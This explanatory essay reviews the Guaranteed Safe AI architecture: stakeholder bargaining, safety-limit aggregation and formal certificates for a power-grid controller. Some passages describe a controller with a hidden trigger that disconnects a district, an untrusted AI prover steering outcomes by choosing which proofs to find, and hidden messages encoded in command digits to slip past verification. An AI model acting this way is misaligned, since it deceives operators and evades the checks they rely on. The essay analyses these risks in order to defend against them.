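A party can gain by claiming to have a turbine it never built. If the steelworks falsely reports a fallback of 5 instead of 1, its expected utility rises from 6 to 7.9. An auditor can check whether the turbine exists and what it costs to run, but it is harder to check how much a household would mind a winter evening without power.

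This problem has no complete solution. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied trade between a buyer and a seller who each know privately what the goods are worth to them. They showed that if either could turn out to value the goods more, no procedure without an outside subsidy can give both a reason to be honest, leave neither worse off than if they had not traded, and complete every worthwhile trade. The architecture's bargaining involves more parties and options, but its designers should expect to give up something similar.

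Parties have an especially strong temptation to misreport their attitudes to risk. Suppose two parties are dividing savings of £3 million and get nothing if they fail to agree. One values money in proportion to the amount, and the other in proportion to its square root, which makes it more averse to risk. Nash's solution gives the risk-averse party £1 million and the other £2 million. A party that is more afraid of ending up with nothing does worse, so it would benefit from pretending to be less afraid.

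The parties also have to agree on who can take part. In their critique, Kolly and Segerie ask who the stakeholders would be (countries, religions, companies or future generations, for example), who would represent them, and how much weight each would have. Dalrymple recognises that imposing the architecture isn't enough, because someone must also decide who gets to be a "high-bargaining-power" stakeholder. He suggests citizens' assemblies or elected representatives.

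Nash's solution can give parties different weights by raising each party's gain to the power of its weight. If both fallbacks are 1 and the steelworks has twice the households' weight, the deal moves from (6, 7) to about (7.5, 5.1). The steelworks could get the same result by splitting into two companies that each have a seat, so any rule for assigning seats must also define who counts as a separate party.

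In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) count everyone affected as a stakeholder, including the general public. Few of these people are experts, so advocacy groups or regulators might represent them. The paper also argues that the relative weights should be decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers, because otherwise technical arguments could override the public's views. This leaves open who appoints the council. Existing law and an elected government can settle that for the grid, but no body has an undisputed right to decide for a system that affects every country.

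People who aren't born yet can't report utilities, vote or walk away, so they need a representative. On a power grid, for example, someone needs to speak for them when a policy wears out batteries that later customers will have to replace. It is hard to decide how much weight that representative should have. If the weight is proportional to their numbers, future people could outvote everyone alive, but a single seat might give billions of them only as much influence as one company.

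The disagreement point for future people is even harder to define. If the AI race ends in extinction, they never exist, and people disagree about whether that is bad for them. Counting it as a terrible fallback would be a mistake under any of the three solutions, because a party with a worse fallback gets a worse deal. It seems safer to protect future people through the specification, with limits that no bargain can trade away, and to leave them able to change whatever today's parties agree on.

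### Parties that believe different things

When the parties disagree about facts, fixed weights no longer produce the best deal by the parties' own standards. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a cake. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. If their robot always divides the cake equally, each gets 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

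Neither of them cares about the colour, but both prefer this bet to sharing. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't carry out this bet. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot divides every cake equally. Above 2/3 Alice gets every cake, and below 1/3 Bob does.

Critch's general result is that the weights in a Pareto-optimal policy must change with what the system observes. Party j starts with a weight wⱼ, and after some observations its weight is proportional to:

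wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations, given the system's actions)

Here Pⱼ is the probability that party j's model assigned to those observations. The formula resembles Bayes' rule, but it updates how much the system serves each party. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight rises to 90% and she gets the whole cake.

The effect could be severe on the grid. Suppose the steelworks' model gives a 1% chance of a storm each week, the households' model gives 5%, and the parties start with equal weights. After a year without storms, the steelworks would have about 90% of the weight. With one storm it would have 62%, and with two, 24%. After a calm year, the controller would therefore favour the steelworks even in decisions that have nothing to do with the weather, such as who loses power first when a cable fails.

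The households would have accepted this arrangement only because they expected to win the bet. A year later, they may not see why they should lose their power supply because a forecast was wrong, and they may not have understood that they were betting. The arrangement also gives both parties a reason to tamper with the weather records.

Critch and Russell's result assumes that the parties still disagree after learning one another's beliefs and taking them into account. Stakeholders who have just started working together in a version-control system may not have done this yet. Comparing their evidence before they bargain could remove some of their disagreement and some of the unintended betting it causes.

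The result also assumes that each party assigns a single probability to each event. A cautious party with a credal set accepts fewer bets. If Alice knew only that the chance of a red cake was between 40% and 95%, the bet would be worth as little as 0.4 × 30 = 12 to her, and she would rather share. If both parties on the grid accepted the forecasters' whole range of 1% to 5%, they would have no disagreement to bet on. So the credal sets that protect the safety proof could also make the bargain more stable.

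Where real disagreements remain, the operator could require the safety specification to hold in every party's model and let the weights shift only within that limit. A week-long policy also leaves little time for the weights to change. A calm week would raise the steelworks' weight from 50% to only 51%, though a storm would still reduce it to 17%.

### Choosing with partial information

ARIA funded research on these problems as part of Safeguarded AI. Its call for proposals of October 2024 offered £3.4 million for projects of up to 18 months, starting in March 2025. The open problems it listed included finding "quantitative bargaining solutions" for parties with irreconcilable goals and attitudes to risk, and eliciting societal risk curves, which show how often people will tolerate accidents of a given severity. The nuclear and aviation industries use such curves for accidents that kill people.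 For the grid, people might tolerate an outage affecting 1,000 homes once a year, but one affecting 100,000 homes only once in fifty years.

ARIA selected six teams, including Markus Brill's, which works on aggregating safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya's, which works on specifications that groups of people write through deliberation. The other four work on AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations, and ways to verify an AI system without revealing private information. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann still describes aggregation as an open challenge, especially when information about people's preferences and attitudes to risk is partial or uncertain.

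*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026), a paper with ARIA funding, assumes that a developer proposes lotteries over the available options and stakeholders reveal only whether they accept each one. Stakeholders accept a lottery if their expected utility reaches a private minimum. This minimum may be what they get from the current system, so it acts as their disagreement point. In one example, each of three options is unacceptable to somebody, but everyone accepts a lottery that selects those options with probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15%. The paper's algorithms either find a lottery that everyone accepts or prove that none exists, in which case the developer needs new options.

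A deal that everyone accepts can still be unfair. With the turbine in place, both parties would accept the balanced policy, although the steelworks gains only 1 and the households gain 6. But yes-or-no answers can reveal enough to calculate Nash's solution. The operator can offer the steelworks a lottery between the high-reserve and low-price policies, and raise the probability of the low-price policy until the steelworks accepts, which happens at 3/8. If the balanced policy replaces the low-price policy in the lottery, the steelworks accepts at 3/4. These two numbers imply that the steelworks' gains over its fallback from the low-price, balanced and high-reserve policies are in the ratio 5 to 1 to −3. No other information about the steelworks' gains is needed, because Nash's solution doesn't depend on the units in which they are measured.

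The households would accept all three policies, so the operator couldn't learn their minimum from their answers. The operator would have to add a policy they would refuse, such as one that cuts off their power every evening, and ask about lotteries that include it. The method also relies on honest answers, and the steelworks could still claim a higher minimum than it has.

Often no lottery satisfies everyone. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) describes a cautious chatbot that gives harmful replies to 0.1% of risky prompts but refuses 15% of harmless requests, and a permissive one that gives harmful replies to 0.9% and refuses 3%. Sending 55% of conversations to the cautious version and the rest to the permissive one satisfies both a safety team that allows 0.5% harmful replies and a customer that allows 10% refusals. If a regulator then limits harmful replies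 to 0.3%, at least 75% of conversations must go to the cautious version, but the customer's limit on refusals allows at most 58%.

One response is to satisfy as many stakeholders as possible, but this ignores how far a lottery exceeds a stakeholder's limit. Using only the cautious version exceeds the customer's limit by five percentage points, while sending 75% of conversations to it exceeds the limit by two, yet both count equally as rejections. Teh and Goldberg therefore measure the distance from each lottery to the nearest point on the boundary of what a stakeholder would accept. They combine these distances in an average that can give extra weight to the largest ones. This seems better suited to safety limits, where the size of a violation usually matters. It also requires a way to compare violations between stakeholders, and geometric distance doesn't necessarily measure how much a violation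 harms someone.

Consulting every stakeholder may be impractical. An earlier paper, *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026), minimises the number of rejections and studies what happens when a developer consults only some stakeholders. If there are at least three options and the developer chooses which stakeholders to consult by a fixed rule, it can guarantee nothing to the others, however many questions it asks. Random sampling does provide a guarantee, and the sample size needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the population. In simulations with 500 stakeholders, a lottery based on a random sample of 120 had on average fewer than ten more rejections than the best possible lottery. A grid operator that always consults the same large customers should therefore also consult randomly chosen households.

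Minorities need protection even when everyone takes part. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, a product of Brill's ARIA project, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) look for the set of options a society should permit, and leave the final choice for later. Each voter ranks the options and marks the acceptable ones. They mention energy grids, where people must decide which actions a controller may take without human approval.

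Under their preferred rule, the approval-weighted veto core, a group can block an option if all its members find the option unacceptable and rank it low enough. The larger the group is compared with the number of people who approve of the option, the less extreme its dislike has to be. A united minority of 20% can block the quarter of the options it ranks lowest, since 20/80 is 25%. No option passes without the approval of at least half the voters.

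Dong and colleagues tested several rules on five datasets, including political surveys and people's priorities for allocating donated kidneys. In 37 of the 60 kidney cases, simple majority approval let through options that a minority should have been able to block. In all 60, a version of the veto that ignored how many people approved let through an option that most voters rejected. The approval-weighted rule made neither error in any dataset. The study assumes that voters are honest, so it doesn't show how well the rule would resist people who exaggerate their objections.

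This rule would improve on the weighted majority vote in Dalrymple's proposal. On the grid, the parties could use it to remove policies that impose too much on a minority, such as one that cuts off the same village whenever supply is short, and then apply Nash's solution to the rest. The village's protection would depend on how many people live there and how strongly they object, not on whether they could afford their own turbine.

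## Training a policy and proving limits on what it does

The bargaining solver can choose only among policies that training has produced, and the operator can deploy the chosen policy only with a proof that it meets the safety specification. Dalrymple's third assumption, model-checking feasibility, is that it will be possible to produce such proofs for neural networks that do useful work.

Dalrymple's 2022 post assumes that the proof method will work soon enough for a powerful coalition to gain by switching to it. The method would come too late if someone had already built a dangerous AI.

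### From training to an accepted proof

The grid controller first trains in the world model. According to Kolly and Segerie, the proof search begins once the controller performs well enough there. An AI system looks for a certificate showing, for example, that the probability of a blackout in the coming week stays below 0.4% under every distribution in the credal set.

The search may instead find a counterexample, which is a distribution in the credal set under which blackouts exceed the limit, such as one with storms in 5% of weeks. A single simulated blackout isn't enough, because the specification allows a few. Developers then add runs from that distribution to the training data, train the controller further and search again. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis lists this method, counterexample-guided reinforcement learning, among its options. Another option is to use the verifier during training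 to block actions it would reject, so that the controller doesn't waste time learning about them.

If developers train a system on the test questions it failed, it may learn only those answers, and the test no longer measures much. Training on counterexamples doesn't weaken a proof in this way, because a proof covers every case in the model, so a controller that has only memorised earlier counterexamples will fail on a new one.

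The search can also run out of time without finding either a certificate or a counterexample, so nobody knows whether the controller is unsafe or just hard to analyse. The developers can then buy more computing time or change the network. The 2024 thesis proposes a training loop that makes networks easier to verify, for example by pruning (removing connections) or distillation (training a smaller network to imitate a larger one), though the simpler network may perform worse. The developers could also loosen the specification until a controller passes, and they will be tempted to do so if the project is late.

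If the search finds a certificate, it goes to the small trusted checker. People have to understand the checker but not the proof, which may be millions of lines long. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* puts such a checker at a few hundred lines of code.

### A certificate for the grid's frequency

Let x be the grid's deviation from 50 hertz, scaled so that equipment disconnects when x reaches 1 or −1. At each step the controller halves the deviation, and then random changes in demand push it up or down by 0.1, with equal probability:

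next x = x/2 ± 0.1

Suppose the deviation starts at zero, and the operator wants a limit on the chance that it reaches 1 or −1 within ten steps. Simulating every sequence of pushes would be easy here (there are 1,024) but hopeless on a real grid. A certificate replaces the simulation with a function V that measures how close the system is to trouble. Take V = x². After one step, its expected value is the average of the two possibilities:

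½(x/2 + 0.1)² + ½(x/2 − 0.1)² = x²/4 + 0.01

This is at most x² + 0.01, so the expected value of V rises by no more than 0.01 per step, wherever the system is. If we end each run as soon as the deviation reaches the unsafe set, the expected value of V after ten steps is at most 0.1. V is never negative, and it is at least 1 in every run that reached the unsafe set, so the probability of reaching that set within ten steps is at most 10%.

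The true chance is zero. If the deviation is at most 0.2, halving it leaves at most 0.1, and the push brings it back to at most 0.2, so it stays well below 1.

The 10% limit is therefore sound (the true probability in the model is never higher) but loose (the true probability may be much lower). A loose limit can't cause an operator to accept a dangerous controller, but it can cause them to reject a safe one. An operator who requires a limit of 5% would have to reject this controller based on this certificate, although nothing is wrong with the controller.

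A better choice of V helps a great deal:

| Function V | Largest expected rise per step | Proven limit over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the deviation | 0.1 | 100% |
| Its square | 0.01 | 10% |
| Its fourth power | 0.00016 | 0.16% |

The controller and the model are the same in every row. Much of the difficulty of verification is in finding a good V, which Dalrymple wants AI to do.

The limit gets worse over longer periods. With the square, it reaches 100% after a hundred steps, which makes it useless. Renewing the proof every ten steps doesn't fully restore the original 10%, because the next period may start from a deviation of 0.2 instead of zero, which raises the limit to 14%.

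### The main kinds of certificate

The argument from x² uses a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present one. Here that quantity is V plus 0.01 for each remaining step, since V alone can rise in expectation. Supermartingales suit systems with real randomness because they put an upper limit on a probability. One variety, the reach-avoid supermartingale, also covers a goal, such as returning close to 50 hertz without crossing the limit on the way.

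A barrier certificate proves that the system can't cross a certain boundary. The range of deviations between −0.2 and 0.2 contains the starting point and nothing unsafe, and no step leads out of it, so the chance of reaching an unsafe state is zero for any number of steps. This holds even if the odds of an upward push are unknown, because only the size of the push matters. With x², the ten-step limit would rise to about 13% if those odds were unknown.

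Counterexamples help find certificates as well as controllers. If an AI first proposes a barrier at 0.15, the checker can return a deviation of exactly 0.15, which can grow to 0.175 in one step. The AI then tries 0.2, and the proof succeeds.

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles down. Without the random pushes, x² falls to a quarter of its value at every step, so the deviation shrinks toward zero. The random pushes keep the system from ever coming to complete rest.

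These three certificates all require an inequality to hold for every state in some region. That takes a line of algebra when the controller is a formula. When it is a neural network, branch and bound can do the work. Suppose a tiny network has learned to halve the deviation. It has two units: P equals x when x is positive and is otherwise zero, while N equals −x when x is negative and is otherwise zero. The deviation after the controller acts is

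x − P/2 + N/2

For the barrier at 0.2, this expression has to stay between −0.1 and 0.1 before the push. A crude calculation uses only the range of each term. Since x lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and P and N lie between 0 and 0.2, it gives a range of −0.3 to 0.3, which is too wide. The algorithm therefore branches at zero. When x is positive, P = x and N = 0, so the expression equals x/2, which is at most 0.1. The negative half works the same way. Both regions meet the requirement, and the list of regions with their limits is the certificate.

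Every unit whose sign is still undecided can double the number of cases. Two such units are manageable, but fifty could produce about 10^15 regions in the worst case. With that many, the order in which the algorithm splits the units determines whether it finishes in a practical amount of time.

### Why the search can use an AI that nobody trusts

Suppose an AI advises splitting the range at 0.1 instead of zero. Both units remain undecided in the region from −0.2 to 0.1, so the calculated limit there is still too loose and the algorithm has to split the region again. The advice adds computing time but can't produce a false proof, because the checker recalculates the limit in every final region and confirms that the regions leave no gaps.

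The same holds for language models that write proofs as text. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of their best applications, since it doesn't matter if they hallucinate.

The checker has to be correct, which is why its small size matters. It also has to list every assumption a proof uses, because an AI could prove false claims about the grid by assuming that cables never fail. Ammann's 2026 thesis therefore describes stored theorems as true only relative to the checker and its axioms.

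Kolly and Segerie describe an experiment to build such an adviser. Researchers would record the choices that existing solvers make with hand-written rules, fine-tune a language model to imitate those choices, replace the rules with the model, and train it further with a reward for each problem solved. About two years later, a review of the plan under their post reported that the experiment hadn't happened.

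Dalrymple also likes this arrangement because it gives AI systems little opportunity to misbehave. Suggesting where to split a region seems to him a poor way to coordinate with other AIs or seek power. He is mostly right, but the AI making the suggestions could still influence the outcome by quickly finding proofs for the policies it prefers and failing to find them for the others. Every policy it let through would meet the specification, so the harm would be limited to what the specification allows. An operator could reduce this influence by giving the same policies to several unrelated provers.

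### What a proof can do about inner misalignment

Inner misalignment occurs when a trained system has learned a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. Such a system may behave well throughout training and then behave badly in new conditions. Dalrymple argues that the bad behaviour is what matters, whatever its cause, and that model checking could rule it out entirely, relative to the formal specification.

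Suppose the grid controller has learned to operate normally until it receives a particular sequence of meter readings, then disconnect a district. Testers would probably never try that sequence, but if the model allows the meters to report any sequence, the proof has to cover it. The search will either find the trigger or fail to find a certificate, and in both cases the controller stays switched off. This doesn't require anyone to work out the network's goals, which is the strongest argument for proofs over tests when a system may be smarter than its testers.

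However, the guarantee depends heavily on the specification. A controller that secretly favours one battery owner passes if the specification doesn't cover fairness. The model matters just as much. If it excludes certain meter readings, the proof doesn't cover a trigger that uses them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the wider approach, lists the related objection that a clever AI could hide harmful effects inside solutions that pass the check. The grid controller might encode messages in the last digits of its dispatch commands. If nobody in the model reads those digits, the messages have no effect there, so the proof is valid but doesn't cover them. Rounding the commands would help with this particular trick.

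The method replaces questions about a network's hidden goals with questions about a world model and a specification, which people can at least read.

### Settling for less than a proof

Some policies will be too hard to bound in this way. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that absolute proof and guesswork are not the only options, and distinguishes three kinds of guarantee. A yes-or-no proof might show that two generators never run at the same time. A sound bound shows that a probability is no higher than some number. An asymptotic guarantee shows only that an estimate would become correct if the computation ran long enough.

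The last kind is much weaker, because nobody knows how wrong its estimate is at any given time. If a failure in the grid model requires a combination of faults that occurs once in ten million weeks, a million simulated weeks will probably miss it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks verifiers from 0 to 10 and argues that a strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the estimate has a known margin of error after a finite time. Level 9 gives sound bounds, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. The 2024 thesis also accepted level 7, which is asymptotic but searches hard for failures, even though the programme aims for quantitative guarantees.

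Sampling can give a finite margin with little computation when the probabilities are known. If 30,000 independent runs produce no harm, the operator can be 95% confident that the chance of harm is below 1 in 10,000. To prevent an AI from choosing lucky runs, Dalrymple would have the checker confirm that the random numbers came from a public source. But the runs test only one distribution, and the specification has to hold for the worst distribution in the credal set. Finding that distribution again requires a search, which can miss it.

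### How large a network can people verify?

Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017, and that branch and bound had raised this to about a million by 2022. Those figures are now out of date, and they are for an easier task than the one the architecture requires. Results for the largest networks typically concern a single decision, such as whether an image classifier keeps its answer when someone slightly alters one picture. A grid controller, by contrast, acts repeatedly, and each action changes the state in which it takes the next one.

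Errors in the calculation then build up. If a verifier overestimates the range of possible deviations by 20% at every step, the range is about six times too wide after ten steps and more than 50,000 times too wide after sixty. Certificates such as barriers avoid this because the verifier checks only a single step, starting from every state in a region.

Checking every state takes far more computation as the number of variables grows. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives ten regions for one variable, a million for six, and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. Branch and bound can rule out large regions at once, so it rarely has to check them all, but a regional power grid has far more than a hundred variables. Published proofs about neural controllers have mostly covered systems with only a few variables, such as a pole balancing on a cart or a small drone. Kolly and Segerie wrote in 2023 that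 model checking for reinforcement-learning agents was limited to simple environments, and doubted it would scale up within a few years.

In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann still cautions that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable. She is more hopeful about neural certificates, where a second neural network computes V. Developers train this network until the expected value of V behaves as required. A verifier searches for states where it doesn't, and developers add those states to the training data. Nobody has to guess a formula like x⁴, but the verifier has to bound two networks instead of one. It also has to cover the states between samples, because satisfying the condition at even a billion sampled states doesn't prove that V satisfies it everywhere.

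Splitting the problem into parts looks more promising for the grid. If a hundred parts have one variable each and limited effects on one another, ten regions per part make a thousand regions instead of 10¹⁰⁰. Each part then needs a contract, like the assumptions and guarantees that link the battery sites to their shared cable. Engineers can write a contract for a battery, but a neural network inside a larger system often has no specification of its own. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points to techniques that infer the division and the contracts automatically. This approach suits grids fairly well because people built them from separate parts. It will help less where everything affects everything else, as in a financial panic.

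### What AI has achieved with software

Proofs about ordinary programs have advanced much faster. The usual benchmark is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Few organisations could afford that except for the most critical software.

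In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the company's AI model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the formal-methods company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026). The people who verified the seL4 kernel produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, so writing that many lines at their pace would take 18,000 person-years. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because machine-written proofs can be wordy and the seL4 team proved a stronger property, that the kernel does what its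 specification requires.

Claude proved a narrower property, described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Starting from any of 239 test entry points, and for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) explains that the researchers got their specifications with almost no extra work by converting existing tests into formal statements. A typical program had 18,000 machine instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof.

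The search for proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in a widely used library for reading XML files, and Claude prepared fixes for them. This work applied the loop of proof, counterexample and correction that Dalrymple described to real programs. OpenNET adds that in at least one case Claude proved more than the absence of crashes, showing that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

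These results are strong evidence for one part of the assumption, which was still a hope when Dalrymple wrote his post in 2022. An untrusted AI can do a huge amount of proof search while a checker verifies its proofs, and the cost of expert labour, long the main obstacle, has fallen sharply.

### Why a neural controller is harder than a library

The main difference is that a program's structure reflects its programmer's reasoning. A programmer who writes a loop usually knows why it stops and why it never reads past the end of the data. A prover can reconstruct those reasons and turn them into a proof, piece by piece. Training gives a neural network no such structure. The network may keep the frequency stable because thousands of weights happen to balance one another, and there may be no short explanation for a prover to find.

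When a proof about a library fails, an AI can often correct a few lines and keep most of the proof. But retraining a network can change all its weights at once, so the verifier has to bound the network again from the beginning. The old V may still work, which would save some of the search, but the verifier would still have to repeat all the checks.

The physical model adds its own problems because no manual defines what demand will be on a cold evening. A processor's manual defines exactly what each instruction does, and even so the proofs about the libraries apply to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance mission to Mars, where engineers had a guarantee that the lander's software would run as designed but no guarantee about the landing itself.

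Probabilities make this harder, because a proof about a software library either succeeds or fails, while a proof about the grid has to establish a probability bound below the agreed limit. A valid proof that the probability is at most 10% is no use to an operator who needs it to be at most 0.4%.

The proof also assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its arithmetic. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis suggests, as a stretch goal, software that compiles a network into a program with high assurance that the program computes the function the proof is about. The recent progress with code looks directly useful for this.

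The progress may help even more if developers replace the neural network with ordinary software that AI writes or extracts from a trained network, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests. In 2024 this looked like it would sacrifice performance. Now that AI can write large programs and prove things about them, it may be the easier way to build a verified grid controller. A neural network could still supply the forecasts if the proof allows for errors in them. It is less clear that anyone could write readable code for the tasks that make very capable AI attractive.

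### Greenblatt's doubts

Ryan Greenblatt, who found the cost estimate for the world model implausible, also counts model checking among his main disagreements with the plan. In a comment under *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, he says it will probably be unworkable, though he is less confident of this than of his doubts about the world model. He thinks the two problems compound each other, and he is very sceptical that anyone could prove anything about the predictions of a model too detailed to run on many inputs.

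The frequency example partly answers Greenblatt's objection. The barrier at 0.2 covers an unlimited number of steps without anyone running the model. But the proof was easy because the rule for one step fits on a line. If a single step takes an hour to compute, proving that an inequality holds after that step from every possible state could be far harder than simulating a few runs. The objection is therefore strong against one enormous simulation and weaker against a model built from simple parts with contracts between them.

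He also objects that when an AI writes software, the world model would have to distinguish safe code from code with a hidden vulnerability, or the AI could never run any code. He expects this to take nearly as much intelligence as the AI has. The proofs about 123 libraries weaken this objection, because an AI can now supply a proof along with its program, and a simple checker can use it to confirm that the program has no memory errors, even if the checker couldn't find such errors on its own. But the specification that Claude used doesn't rule out every hidden flaw, such as a program sending passwords to a stranger without crashing.

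A commenter who defended the paper replied that useful proofs often require modelling only a small part of the world. Cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without predicting what its users will do, and engineers can show that a bridge will survive an earthquake without modelling the climate. Greenblatt agreed that such checks improve safety, but asked for interesting cases that a purpose-built world model can handle and conventional tools can't.

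That is the right demand, and a grid controller would be a good way to meet it. The 2024 thesis set out to demonstrate, in simulation, a learned controller that has proven limits and outperforms uncertified ones. Success would show that the assumption holds for at least one system of practical importance. Greenblatt's test, a robot factory designed by a superhuman AI, is much harder because the policy would be larger, the model would include people, and the designs would be new to engineers. Recent progress with software makes the grid proof look achievable if engineers keep the controller simple, but it gives much less reason to expect a proof about the factory.

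## From the verified simulation to the real world

A proof that the grid controller causes blackouts in at most 0.4% of weeks applies to the real grid if the grid behaves in one of the ways the model allows, the sensors are as accurate as the proof assumes, and the computer runs exactly the controller that the checker approved. The proof doesn't establish how likely these conditions are to hold.

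### How the model and the grid can differ

The simplest error is a wrong number. For example, engineers may rate a buried cable for damp soil, but the soil carries away less heat in a dry summer. The model can also leave out a process. For example, two inverters that each work well alone may react to each other and make the voltage swing.

Even if the modellers have the right equations, they may not know the starting conditions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that nobody could use a perfect model of physics to work out whether a molecule is toxic without further facts about human cells. On the grid, the controller may depend on the temperature of a cable that has no thermometer.

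Sensors and computers also fail. A battery meter can stick at yesterday's reading. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Dickson's point that a short circuit or a defective transistor could still have caused the verified software on the Perseverance lander to fail. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs didn't cover.

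People change their behaviour in response to the system. Once drivers are used to self-driving cars, they may become more aggressive around them, so a million safe miles may be weak evidence that the next million will be safe. Battery owners could learn when the controller pays most for power and hold theirs back until then.

The search for a good policy makes all these errors worse. Suppose training produces 1,000 controllers that would each cause blackouts in 0.5% of weeks in the real world. The model's estimate for each one is off by a random amount, typically 0.05 percentage points. A single controller has only about a 2% chance of appearing to meet the 0.4% limit. But the best-looking of the 1,000 will appear to have a rate of about 0.34%, so it will pass even though none of them should. A proof doesn't prevent this, because the model does imply the lower figure.

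### How accurate the model has to be

Let p be the risk that the proof allows, and let e be the largest difference between the probability that the model gives to any event and that event's real probability. Statisticians call e the total variation distance. Since harm is one of the events it covers:

real risk ≤ p + e

If the stakeholders set a limit of 1 in 10,000 and the proof gives a bound of 1 in 20,000, e can be at most 1 in 20,000. If the model is a credal set, e is the distance from reality to the nearest distribution in the set, so it is zero if the set contains the true distribution.

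The distance applies to whole trajectories, so small errors add up. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a simple version of the calculation. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proven safe for n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts once a minute takes 10,080 steps a week. With an ε of one in a million, the model has about a 1% chance of being wrong during the week. Reducing that chance to one in 10,000 requires an ε of about one in 100 million.

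No grid model is that accurate in every detail. A small e is enough for safety, but it isn't necessary. If the model predicts a frequency of exactly 49.97 hertz and the real one is 49.98, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, although the difference is harmless. It is usually more realistic to make the model's predictions wide enough to include the truth than to make them precise.

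The distance also depends on the controller. A model may closely fit ten years of records because the old controller always kept the batteries half full. Those records provide little evidence of how the batteries would behave under a new controller that nearly empties them every evening.

### What testing alone would take

An operator could skip the model and test the controller directly. If the real risk of harm were 1 in 10,000 per trial, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 30,000 trials. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without harm, the same number as in simulation. If one trial causes harm, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

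If each trial is a week on the real grid, 30,000 trials take about 575 years. Running the controller on a hundred grids would cut this to under six years, but grids that share weather and equipment don't provide independent trials. A single year without a failure shows only that the weekly risk is probably below 5.6%.

Proof lets engineers test the parts of the grid separately and calculate what follows for the whole. This helps because someone still has to show that e is small, and measuring e directly, with the whole grid treated as a black box, would take at least as many trials as testing the controller.

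Suppose harm occurs only if two backup generators both fail to start on the same evening. If each fails at most once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that one generator meets its 1-in-100 limit takes 299 starts without a failure, so about 600 starts can replace 30,000 trials of the pair. These shorter tests are enough only if the failures are independent. If a tenth of each generator's failures come from a shared cause, such as frozen fuel, both will fail about once in 900 attempts.

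Measurements of the parts are also reusable. Testers have to repeat all 30,000 black-box trials after a controller is retrained, but the generator data remain valid for every later proof. A proof also covers rare combinations of events that testers would probably never see, if the model includes them.

Engineers already rely on this division of labour for bridges, since they don't test a design by building thousands of copies and counting the collapses. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and credits better theory with later reducing the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Better steel and regular inspections presumably helped too, but the example still shows that a model can support very low failure rates if people keep checking it against the world.

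### Making the model cautious

The proposal's main protection is over-approximation, which means the model allows everything the real system might do, and usually more. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The prediction is imprecise, but if it is true, a proof can rely on it.

This works well even for people, the hardest part of the grid to predict. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Suppose 2,000 homes have batteries that can each draw or supply at most 5 kilowatts. If all the batteries switch from full charging to full discharging at once, the load changes by 20 megawatts. A controller that can absorb that change is safe whatever the owners do with their batteries, even if they use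 AI systems that try to outwit it.

The operator pays for 20 megawatts of flexibility it may never need. The battery count also has to stay correct, because another thousand batteries would raise the figure to 30 megawatts. For systems without such physical limits, like financial markets or public opinion, a set wide enough to be safe may be too wide for any useful policy to pass.

The controller also needs the current state of the grid, which it gets by combining many separate estimates. Suppose three meters measure the energy in the same battery, each accurate to within 0.2 megawatt-hours unless it is faulty. They read 10.1, 10.0 and 11.5. The average is 10.5, which is badly wrong if the third meter is faulty. But if at most one meter is faulty, the true value must lie within the error ranges of at least two meters, so it is between 9.9 and 10.2. The proof can then use 9.9 as the worst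 case.

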